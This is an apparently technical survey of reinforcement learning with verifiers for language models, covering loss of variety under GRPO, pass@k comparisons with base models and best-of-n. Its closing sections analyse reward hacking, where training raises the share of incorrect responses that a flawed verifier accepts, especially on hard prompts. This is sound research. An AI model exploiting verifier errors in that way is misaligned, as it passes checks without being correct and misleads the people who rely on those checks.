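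*Rate or Fate?* proves a winner-take-all result for GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty. The paper groups responses by recurring ways of solving a problem and tracks each group's probability under the average update. If the verifier is better than chance, the probability of incorrect solutions goes to zero, and the probability of the correct approach that was most common at the start goes to one, unless there was an exact tie at the start. With a perfect verifier, the probability of an incorrect solution eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps.

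The grouping matters when applying these results to language models. Two particular 500-token solutions might each have a probability of 10^−60, in which case the formula for separate scores predicts practically no drift between them. But a language model generates one token at a time, and an early choice can commit it to a whole approach. If two first steps have the same chance q of leading to a pass, and q is above the current pass rate μ, a similar calculation shows that the log-odds between them grow at the rate (π₁ − π₂)(q − μ). The drift therefore acts on common choices, such as whether to set up an equation or try small cases. Real networks also share weights between responses and between prompts, which can strengthen or reverse the drift.

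A KL penalty does oppose the drift. It changes the derivative for each response to

π(y) × (verdict − β log(π(y)/base(y)) − J),

where J is the current value of the penalised objective. This is zero for every response only at the exact tilt, so with separate scores and enough time training would get there. However, the correction for a response also has the factor π(y). Once a passing response has become rare, the penalty restores it very slowly, and a small β makes this slower still.

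### When the model cannot represent the filtered model

In Dymetman's toy experiment, mentioned earlier, training faces another obstacle because the policy can't represent the filtered model. Sequences have three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and pass if the first and last match, so nine of the 27 pass. The base model picks each token using all the earlier ones, with mildly uneven random preferences. The trained policy is a bigram model, which picks each token using only the previous one.

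With so few sequences, he could compute the objective and its gradient exactly, without sampling. For each value of λ, he started from the base model and took 8,000 gradient steps.

| λ | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.1 | spread over all 27 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread widely |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
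| 20 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives roughly half its probability to the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The trained policy gives those six almost no probability. Eight other random base models showed the same pattern after training, with an average pass rate of 0.996 and an average entropy of 0.23 at λ = 50.

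Dymetman blames the combination of a limited model and a large λ, which makes variety count for little. A policy that repeats one passing sequence is easy to represent, while one that spreads its probability over all passing sequences in the right proportions is hard. He also found bigram policies that were much closer to the filtered model. The closest had a KL(filtered ‖ π) of about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the trained policy at large λ, but it passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. A bigram model cannot both pass reliably and cover the passing sequences, and few developers would choose a 39% pass rate.

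The limited model explains only part of the collapse. A bigram policy that always passes can produce at most three different sequences, because its second token must determine the other two. It can reach three by, for example, picking the first token freely and copying it twice, which gives 000, 111 and 222. If this policy keeps the base model's odds among those sequences, it is closer to the base model than a policy that always writes 000. Both policies always pass, so the one with three sequences scores higher at every positive β. The best bigram policy at large λ therefore keeps three sequences, and the drop from three to one is a failure of gradient ascent.

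Dymetman found further support for this when he repeated the experiment with a policy that could represent the filtered model. For large λ, gradient ascent still collapsed. Early in training, the gradient of the pass rate was so steep that the policy concentrated on a few sequences before the penalty had much effect. Starting from the solution for a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse. If the same holds for large models, lowering β gradually would preserve more variety than starting with a tiny β, even though the final exact optimum is the same.

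It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. A modern transformer can easily remember the first token of a sequence. There are proofs that for some simple verifiers no standard autoregressive model can match the filtered model exactly, but they don't establish how close a large one can get. The optimisation failure is the more worrying part of the experiment because it doesn't depend on the model being small.

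### Evidence that training stays close to the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that training without a penalty stays close to the base model, although the results so far suggest it should move away. They compared GRPO, with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially, most of all after training on maths.

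Of the quantities tested, the KL divergence between the base and trained models on the new task best predicted forgetting. In a small experiment with images of digits, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the points for both training methods fell on the same curve. For the language models, the figure was 71%. GRPO caused less forgetting because it reached the same accuracy with a smaller divergence. The divergence used here is KL(base ‖ π), the reverse of the usual penalty, so it depends on how much less likely the trained model is to give responses that the base model would give.

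They explain this by noting that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so it can only reweight what the model already writes reasonably often, whereas supervised labels can come from anywhere. To check this, they varied the source of the responses and whether training also made incorrect ones less likely. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from the model's own correct responses also gained accuracy with a small divergence, so the benefit didn't come from penalising errors.

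The digit experiment also tests how close reinforcement learning comes to the filtered model. The network passed if it output any digit with the same parity as the one in the image. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all passed, so many policies were perfect. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the perfect policy with the smallest divergence from the base network, which for KL(π ‖ base) is the filtered model. Supervised training on labels generated from this policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning thus ended closer to the base network than ordinary supervised training but did not reach the closest perfect policy.

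The paper also states that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient methods converge to that closest policy without any penalty. This can't be true in general, because in the four-response example gradient steps lead to always answering C, even though the filtered model is closer to the base model.

The same example shows that a policy can stay close to the base model and still lose much of its variety. At a pass rate of 0.9, the exact tilt is 0.79 nats from the base model and the policy from gradient steps is 0.92 nats away. The extra 0.13 nats is enough to change the odds of C to D from 2 to 8.6. More generally, if one approach accounts for half of the filtered model's responses, dropping all the others adds only log 2 (0.69 nats) to the divergence. So although a small measured divergence is good evidence that a model has kept its other abilities, it is weak evidence that the model has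 kept its alternative ways of solving the problem.

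## Does tilting raise or lower pass@k?

A model that has lost its alternative ways of solving problems may do well on a single attempt and still gain little from repeated attempts. Researchers usually look for this by comparing the base and trained models' pass@k at large k, and several groups have found that the base model scores higher. An exact tilt cannot produce that result. To see why, assume for now that the verifier passes every correct response and no others.

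### What the exact formula implies

For a policy with pass rate μ,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

Tilting changes the failure rate from 1 − p to (1 − p)/Z, where Z = 1 + p(e^λ − 1). If p is strictly between 0 and 1 and λ is positive, Z is greater than 1, so the failure rate falls and pass@k rises for every k. If p = 0, then Z = 1 and pass@k stays at zero. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Since no problem's pass@k falls, the average can't fall either, even if λ differs from problem to problem.

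We can also work out how many base-model responses one tilted response is worth. If n base responses have the same chance of all failing as one tilted response, then (1 − p)^n = (1 − p)/Z, and

n = 1 + log Z / log(1/(1 − p)).

If one tilted response to a problem is as likely to pass as at least one of n base responses, then k tilted responses are as likely to include a pass as nk base responses, for any k, because the failure probabilities of independent responses multiply. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for k, tilting therefore moves each problem's pass@k curve to the left by log n without changing its shape.

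| λ | e^λ | n if p = 0.5 | n if p = 0.1 | n if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 7.2 | 27 | 138 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 14 | 74 | 3,136 |

The value of n never exceeds e^λ, and it is close to e^λ while p·e^λ is small. On a hard problem, the pass@1 of a policy tilted with strength λ is therefore roughly the base model's pass@(e^λ). For example, with p = 0.001 and e^λ = 100, the tilted policy's pass@1 is 9.1%, and the base model's pass@100 is 9.5%.

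On a benchmark with equal numbers of problems at p = 0.5, 0.1, 0.001 and 10^−6, the base model scores 0.15 at pass@1, 0.46 at pass@16 and 0.56 at pass@256. Tilting with λ = 5 raises these scores to 0.52, 0.72 and 0.76. As k grows, both models' scores approach the share of problems with p above zero, so the gap shrinks toward zero, but the tilted model scores higher at every k.

### Best-of-n stays on the tilted curve

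With a pass/fail verifier, best-of-n returns a passing response if there is one, breaking ties at random. Its pass rate is the base model's pass@n, 1 − (1 − p)^n. The selection uses only the verdicts, so its passing outputs have the distribution base(y | pass) and its failing outputs have the distribution base(y | fail). Best-of-n is an exact tilt because its output is a mixture of these two distributions. The same is true of any rule that chooses among base responses using only their verdicts, though λ is negative if the rule prefers failures.

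With p = 0.1, best-of-10 passes 65% of the time, the same rate as a tilt with λ = 2.8. Its divergence from the base model is 0.89 nats, but the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.40. The formula is exact when no two responses can tie, as with the uniform reward in an earlier section. In general it is only an upper bound, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes, and ties make it loose. For best-of-100 it gives 3.62 nats, although the divergence cannot exceed 2.30 when p = 0.1.

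However, a fixed n does not correspond to a fixed λ. Best-of-10 is equivalent to λ = 2.3 on a prompt with p = 0.001 and to λ = 6.9 on a prompt with p = 0.5. On each prompt it lies exactly on the curve of pass rate against divergence, but averaged over prompts of different difficulty, it raises the pass rate less than a single λ would for the same divergence.

With three possible rewards, best-of-n falls below the tilting curve even on one prompt. In an example from the same paper, the responses have base probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 has an average reward of 0.277 at a divergence of 0.60 nats, while a tilt with the same divergence averages 0.373. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the responses, so much of its divergence comes from replacing the worst response with the middle one, which adds little reward. The tilt makes the best response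 more than twice as likely as the middle one, whereas best-of-5 makes it less than half as likely.

The paper's remedy, Soft Best-of-n, draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × reward). As n grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the tilted policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence KL(tilted ‖ soft best-of-n) is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n, so the number of samples enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly like e^λ. At λ = 5, about 3,700 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats.

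### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) published the best-known measurements at large k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other developers had trained using GRPO. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested programming models on LiveCodeBench and two smaller benchmarks, and a vision-language model on problems with diagrams.

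The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks as k rose into the tens or hundreds. Results in programming and visual reasoning were similar. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 solved by both.

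They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO with no KL penalty, on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and held out 821 others. This is their most informative experiment because it follows one model through training and includes the training problems.

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
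| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell by about 43 problems on the held-out set. It also fell on the training problems, so poor generalisation can't be the whole explanation. Without a penalty, the exact optimum would always solve every training problem that the base model can solve at all, so its pass@1 would be at least 67.2%. GRPO's pass@1 was 42.5% after 450 steps, so it was short of the optimum at k = 1 as well as at k = 256.

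Not every run lost coverage (the share of problems that a model solves at least once). When Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms, three exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, by at most 0.6 points. All six exceeded it on MATH500, an easier benchmark. But the GRPO figures in this comparison match those at step 150 in the table, before most of the decline.

Two changes that might have preserved variety gave mixed results. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, though the budget allowed only 220 steps of that run. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The exact formula doesn't explain the second result, since any exact tilt has a higher pass@128 than the base model. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's improved its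 pass@k slightly, but the base model remained ahead.

Their evaluations used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, whereas the proof above compares the models' full distributions. If the tilt is weak, dropping unlikely tokens could in principle reverse the result by removing the only route to a rare correct solution. It can't reverse the result for the filtered model, because every response that model can write is correct.

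### A lower pass@k means a lower pass rate somewhere

On a single problem, pass@k depends only on the pass rate. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time by repeating one solution has the same pass@k on it as a model that solves it 90% of the time in a hundred different ways. So if the average pass@k falls at any k, the trained model must have a lower pass rate than the base model on at least one problem. The common explanation for these results, that training reduces the variety of a model's responses, is therefore incomplete.

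Losing variety can lower pass@k when the model uses the same mix of approaches on problems that need different ones. Suppose that approach X solves 70% of the problems in a benchmark and approach Y solves the other 30%. The base model can't tell the two kinds apart, and uses X on 80% of attempts and Y on the rest. Its pass@1 is 62% and its pass@10 is 97%. If training makes the model use X 99% of the time on every problem, pass@1 rises to 70% while pass@10 falls to 73%. The pass rate on the second kind of problem has dropped from 20% to 1%. This takes about 6 points off pass@1, which is less than the 13 points gained on the first kind, but it takes about 24 points off pass@10, where the first kind had almost no room to improve.

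A fall in pass@k at large k, if it is too large to be noise, is evidence that training has departed from the tilted policy. The model must have become less likely to solve some problems, and a shift in probability among the correct responses to a single problem can't cause that by itself. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on individual Minerva questions. After training, more questions had an accuracy near 1, but more also had an accuracy of 0.

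### Counting the solutions gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted such losses directly in *The Invisible Leash*. They define a model's empirical support as the correct solutions whose probability exceeds a small threshold, so that the model can realistically find them by sampling. They treated all responses with the same correct answer as one solution, so they were in effect counting solved problems. They drew up to 8,192 responses per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some logic puzzles.

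The main test case was ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for an unusually long time. ProRL used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
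| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

An exact tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by μ/p, which is at least 1. Some solutions would therefore rise above the threshold, and none would fall below it. Replacing the reference model doesn't change this prediction, because successive tilts add up to a stronger tilt. In the measurements, however, losses outnumber gains for every model.

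Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A model expected to give one correct response in the whole sample will give none 37% of the time. But if training had changed nothing, chance would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses. The counts for Phi4-Reason-Plus and OLMo-2 are consistent with this, but those for ProRL and Skywork are far too unequal to be explained by chance alone.

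Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's developers think base models do better at large k mainly in specialised domains where they were already well trained, and that RLVR can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere. The counts partly support this. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 39 solutions outside mathematics and only 9 within it, and a few puzzle types, such as one-dimensional pattern completion, showed clear gains at large k. But the model also lost 113 solutions outside mathematics.

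Another objection is that pass@k counts mathematics responses that reach the right number through wrong reasoning, which happens often with enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would give a pass@1024 of 64% and a pass@8192 of 99.97%. This weakens the evidence from pass@k at the largest values of k. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues report a pass@8192 of 93.3% for ProRL's base model and 83.3% for the trained one. The difference is three problems, which a base model with more varied wrong answers could gain by luck.

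Yue and colleagues checked for guessing in two ways. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, at least one response had valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 hardest problems and 23 of the trained model's. They also removed AIME problems the base model could occasionally answer without writing reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 problems were similar. Guessing is much less likely to explain the programming results, because a response must pass a full set of tests.

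Ordinary RLVR barely changed pass@k at large k in experiments by Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their own method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models.

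Their method adds help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 responses per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these, then ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen by difficulty. They point out that a group gives no signal when every response fails, which happens 99.2% of the time with p = 0.001 and groups of 8. This explains why GRPO fails to make hard problems easier, but not why it would make some harder. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions raises p before reinforcement learning begins, so the 9.8 points are not evidence of what RLVR does on its own.

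### How sampling can suppress correct solutions

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for these losses in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*. They group the responses to a prompt into modes, each one way of reaching an answer. They call the effect of training moderate sharpening if every correct mode becomes at least as likely as before, and over-sharpening if any becomes less likely. They first show that the exact optimum of the penalised objective always gives moderate sharpening, which also follows from the factor μ/p.

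They then consider a batch of G responses to one prompt. Let N(y) be the number of times mode y appears in the batch, and A(y) its advantage. The policy that is optimal for this batch is

batch optimum(y) = base(y) × e^(N(y) × A(y)/(βG)) / Z′,

where Z′ makes the probabilities add up to one. A mode that doesn't appear in the batch has N(y) = 0, so its probability is simply divided by Z′. If Z′ is above 1, every mode missing from the batch becomes less likely, including the correct ones.

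Of the four responses from earlier sections, only C and D are correct. Suppose training has already brought the policy to 0.06, 0.04, 0.80 and 0.10 for A, B, C and D, and the next step uses this policy as its reference. A batch of eight contains no D 43% of the time. If the batch is seven Cs and one A, GRPO's advantages are 0.38 for C and −2.65 for A. With β = 1, this gives Z′ = 1.30, so C rises from 0.80 to 0.86, while D falls from 0.10 to 0.077 even though it is correct.

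Fan and colleagues prove that Z′ exceeds 1 if every correct mode in the batch is more likely than every incorrect one. This condition typically holds once the model is already doing well on a prompt. They suggest this is why some recipes benefit from dropping easy prompts.

"Infinite-sample regime" is a misleading name for the benign case, because larger batches don't turn the batch optimum into the exact tilt. As G grows, N(y)/G approaches π(y), the current probability of y, so the exponent approaches π(y) × A(y)/β. In an exact tilt, the exponent is A(y)/β for every correct mode. With large batches, a common correct mode therefore still gains more than a rare one, which is the same drift towards the likelier response that the last section derived for gradient steps. Small batches add random variation, which can determine which of two correct responses becomes more likely when they start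 out equally likely.

Their first experiment shows both effects. They trained a small classifier on an input representing a Persian cat and rewarded it for answering either "Cat" or "Persian". Over 500 steps, it settled on one of the two labels, and early sampling noise determined which one. Larger groups delayed this but didn't prevent it. Standardising the rewards slowed it, while momentum and the AdamW optimiser generally sped it up.

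None of this lowers the pass rate on the prompt being trained, since whichever label the classifier converges to is correct. To explain a fall in pass@k, we need their second mechanism, semantic coupling. Because all prompts share the same weights, reinforcing one answer to a prompt also makes that answer more likely on similar prompts, where it may be wrong. In the second experiment, they again trained only on the Persian input but measured the probability that the classifier labels a Siamese input "Siamese". That probability fell during training, and fell faster when the two inputs were more alike.

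Larger groups also made the fall steeper, so by this account they delay collapse on the trained prompt but do more damage to neighbouring prompts. The experiment is an extreme case because the classifier never trained on the Siamese input and so couldn't correct the error. In real training, neighbouring prompts are usually in the dataset too, but training on them can correct the error only if some of their sampled responses pass, so hard prompts are most at risk.

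Fan and colleagues tested two remedies on language models. The first multiplies the advantage of each passing response by the number of failures in its group, so hard prompts count for more. The second trains an extra network to recognise responses the policy has often produced, then samples fewer of them. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using groups of 8 responses.

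On average over six benchmarks, the first remedy raised pass@8 by 1.4 to 1.8 points over the best of four existing RLVR algorithms, including a rise from 77.0% to 78.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The second remedy made sampling about five times slower, so they tested it only in combination with the first, where it gave a further small gain. The results don't include the base models or larger values of k, so they don't show whether the remedies stop the losses that Wu and colleagues counted. The first remedy treats all passing responses in a group alike, so it doesn't directly favor rare correct solutions.

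### Training towards the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues approach the filtered model using α-DPG, in which a parameter α between 0 and 1 sets how training measures the distance to that target. At α = 0, training minimises KL(filtered ‖ π), which favours coverage. As α approaches 1, the measure approaches KL(π ‖ filtered), which penalises incorrect responses but penalises missing correct ones fairly lightly.

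In practice, each sampled response receives the reward

(filtered(y)/π(y))^(1 − α) − 1,

with an upper limit of 10 for stability. A failing response gets −1, because the filtered model gives it probability zero. A passing response gets more the further the policy's probability for it lies below the target. If α is close to 1, the power is close to 1 for every passing response, so each gets about 0 and the method becomes ordinary REINFORCE. The filtered model's probabilities depend on p, which the researchers estimated from just four responses per problem. An estimate from 128 base-model responses gave no clear improvement.

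They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek theorem prover on about 10,000 Lean problems and tested it on 200 others. Lean checks each proof completely, so lucky guesses are not a concern. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and removed only the least likely tokens, which together held 1% of the probability, so their test matches the exact theory more closely than Yue and colleagues' evaluations do.

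| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training on pass@k directly | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The base model overtook unpenalised GRPO by k = 16, and at k = 256 GRPO left 38 problems unsolved while the base model left 27. On one problem examined, GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, α-DPG was better than the base model at every k, as an exact tilt would be. Its lead at k = 256 was only four problems, so the result for α = 0.96 is better evidence for the method. With that setting, α-DPG nearly matched GRPO at pass@1 and solved ten more problems at pass@256.

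The models that used a wider range of lemmas in their proofs tended to have a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. The exact formula doesn't require this trade-off. The filtered model would prove every problem the base model can prove on its first attempt, so its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%. The exact tilt for β = 0.1 would have a pass@1 of about 86% or more, whereas GRPO with the same β reached 60.7%. The highest pass@1 of any model in the study was 72.2%.

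Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the choice of divergence, combined with a network that can't match the target exactly. They propose starting with a low α and raising it gradually, which could separate this explanation from the effects of the training path. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at high α from the start, the path matters. If the two models end up with the same coverage, the limits of the network are the more likely cause.

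## What happens to true correctness when the verifier makes mistakes?

The pass@k results above assumed a verifier that passes every correct response and no others, which few verifiers do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers of maths answers are almost always right when they pass a response, but on average fail 7% to 14% of the correct ones. Language models used as judges tend instead to pass wrong responses, and one of them produced 33.6% false positives on MATH-500. An exact tilt depends only on the verdicts, so it raises the probability of every response that passes by the same factor, whether or not the response is correct.

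### A straight line in the pass rate

Let g be any true reward, meaning any number that says how good a response really is. It could be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, or it could measure how readable a program is. An earlier section noted that on a single prompt the average true reward is a straight-line function of the pass rate μ. This follows from averaging g over the mixture formula for the tilted policy:

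average of g = μ × g(pass) + (1 − μ) × g(fail) = g(fail) + μ × (g(pass) − g(fail)),

where g(pass) and g(fail) are the base model's averages over its passing and failing responses, which don't depend on λ. Since μ only rises with λ, the true reward moves in one direction only.

When g is correctness, g(pass) is the verifier's precision, the fraction of accepted base-model responses that are correct. The tilted policy's correctness starts at the base model's value and approaches the precision as λ grows. If a third of the responses that pass are correct, and the base model's correctness is at or below a third, no tilt strength can raise it above a third.

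The same limit applies to drawing responses until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured it in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. The tests from these sets served as the verifier, and a program counted as correct if it also passed the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's accuracy was higher than the weaker model's precision.

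### When does correctness rise?

Correctness rises with λ if passing responses are correct more often than failing ones. We can express this through the verifier's error rates. Let c be the probability that a base-model response is correct, TPR the true-positive rate (the fraction of correct responses that pass) and FPR the false-positive rate (the fraction of incorrect responses that pass). The base pass probability is then

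p = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR.

The covariance between being correct and passing is c × TPR − c × p, which simplifies to c(1 − c)(TPR − FPR). Dividing it by the variance of the verdict gives the slope of the straight line:

g(pass) − g(fail) = J × c(1 − c) / (p(1 − p)), where J = TPR − FPR.

J here is Youden's index, not the objective J(π) from the first section. The other factors in the slope are positive, so correctness rises when J is positive, falls when J is negative and doesn't change when J is zero. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the response has J = 0.

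A verifier with no false negatives has a TPR of 1, so its J can't be negative and tilting never lowers correctness on any prompt. A verifier with no false positives has a precision of 1, so tilting favours only the correct responses that pass, and correctness approaches 1 as the tilt strengthens, even if the verifier fails most correct responses. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, training a Qwen model with an arithmetic verifier that failed every answer written in English. The model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, though later than it would have with a correct verifier.

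### Why hard prompts are exposed

The sign of J gives the direction in which correctness moves but little information about its final level. Take two prompts and a verifier with no false negatives. On the easier prompt, the base model writes a correct response with probability 0.02 and an accepted error with probability 0.01. On the harder prompt, these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01.

| λ | Easier: correct | Easier: hacks | Harder: correct | Harder: hacks |
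|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.547 | 0.274 | 0.057 | 0.566 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.905 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

The verifier passes about 1% of incorrect responses on both prompts, so J is 0.99 for each. But the easier prompt ends at 67% correct and the harder one at 9%, and the other 91% of its responses are hacks. Correctness still rises on the harder prompt, from 0.1% to 9%, as it must when J is positive.

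The difference comes from Bayes' rule. Among accepted responses, the odds of a correct one against a hack are

(c/(1 − c)) × (TPR/FPR).

When correct responses become ten times rarer, the odds that a passing response is correct fall about tenfold, even if the verifier is just as accurate. With a false-positive rate of 1%, hacks outnumber correct responses on every prompt the base model solves less than about 1% of the time. Those are also the prompts on which developers have the most to gain from training.

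*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual grading and found that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks. Drawing more samples did not close the gap between automatic and manual grades. Stroebl and colleagues found that, across several model families, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong when the model was less capable. Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests.

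*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that the wrong outputs of stronger models pass fixed checks more often. The formula allows both this and Stroebl and colleagues' result to hold, because this finding is about the false-positive rate, while they measured the hack share. Suppose a better model raises c from 0.5 to 0.9 and its mistakes become subtler, so that FPR rises from 0.1 to 0.3. With no false negatives, the odds of a correct response against a hack still improve, from 10:1 to 30:1. However, an error rate measured on one model's outputs may be wrong for the next model, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring it again whenever the generator changes.

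### λ sets how often hacks occur, not their share

Correct responses and hacks get the same verdict here, so their ratio is the same in every row of the table. There is one hack for every two correct responses on the easier prompt, and ten hacks for every correct response on the harder prompt. The hack share of accepted responses is therefore constant, but the hack rate, which is that share times the pass rate, grows with λ because the pass rate does. Li and colleagues state this as an exact result for every β when the verifier has no false negatives.

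A stronger KL penalty therefore reduces correct responses along with hacks. Reducing λ from 10 to 2 on the harder prompt cuts hacks from 91% of responses to 7%, but it also cuts correct responses from 9% to 0.7%. A developer who discards failing responses is left with fewer responses and about the same proportion of hacks among them.

Only a different verifier or base model changes the hack share. Suppose a second check rejects 90% of the accepted errors and no correct responses. The limiting share of correct responses then rises from 67% to 95% on the easier prompt and from 9% to 50% on the harder one.

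### Random verdicts shrink the tilt

So far a response has always received the same verdict. Now suppose that the verifier redraws its verdict each time, passing any correct response with probability TPR and any incorrect one with probability FPR. The objective contains the expected reward, and for random verdicts this is an average over the verifier's coin flips too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the expectation as

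expected reward = FPR + J × (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect).

Adding the constant FPR to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. The rest of the reward is a perfect verifier's reward multiplied by J, so the optimum is the tilted policy of a perfect verifier with strength Jλ instead of λ. All incorrect responses have the same chance of passing, so tilting doesn't favor any of them over the others. As long as J is positive, correctness tends to 1 as λ grows.

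Suppose the base model is correct 10% of the time, TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.2, so J = 0.7. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on a given response, 0.09 of the base model's probability is on correct responses that pass and 0.18 is on incorrect ones that pass, so the precision is 1/3.

| λ | Correct, fixed errors | Correct, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
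| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1 |

True correctness initially rises at the same rate in both columns. The derivative at λ = 0 is the covariance between correctness and expected reward, J × c(1 − c), or 0.063 here. A developer therefore can't tell from the early part of the curve which column applies. This is one reason to expect what Egashira and colleagues found in training, that neither J nor the overall error rate at the start predicts the outcome.

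The pass rate is more informative, because with random errors even a policy that is always correct passes only 90% of the time, while with fixed errors the pass rate approaches 1. If the pass rate rises above the verifier's true-positive rate, the policy must be avoiding or exploiting some of the errors.

Resampling doesn't benefit from errors being random. It accepts a response after one passing verdict, and in this example such a response is correct with probability 1/3 (the verifier's precision), whether the errors are random or would repeat on a second check. The KL-penalised objective averages over verdicts, so its optimum can be correct with a higher probability than the precision.

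### Which kind of error do real verifiers make?

A program that compares answers or runs tests usually gives the same result each time it checks the same answer, so its errors are fixed. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of maths verifiers in which one accepted any answer off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Tilting towards answers that this verifier passes would leave the odds of an off-by-one answer against a correct one the same as in the base model, however large λ became.

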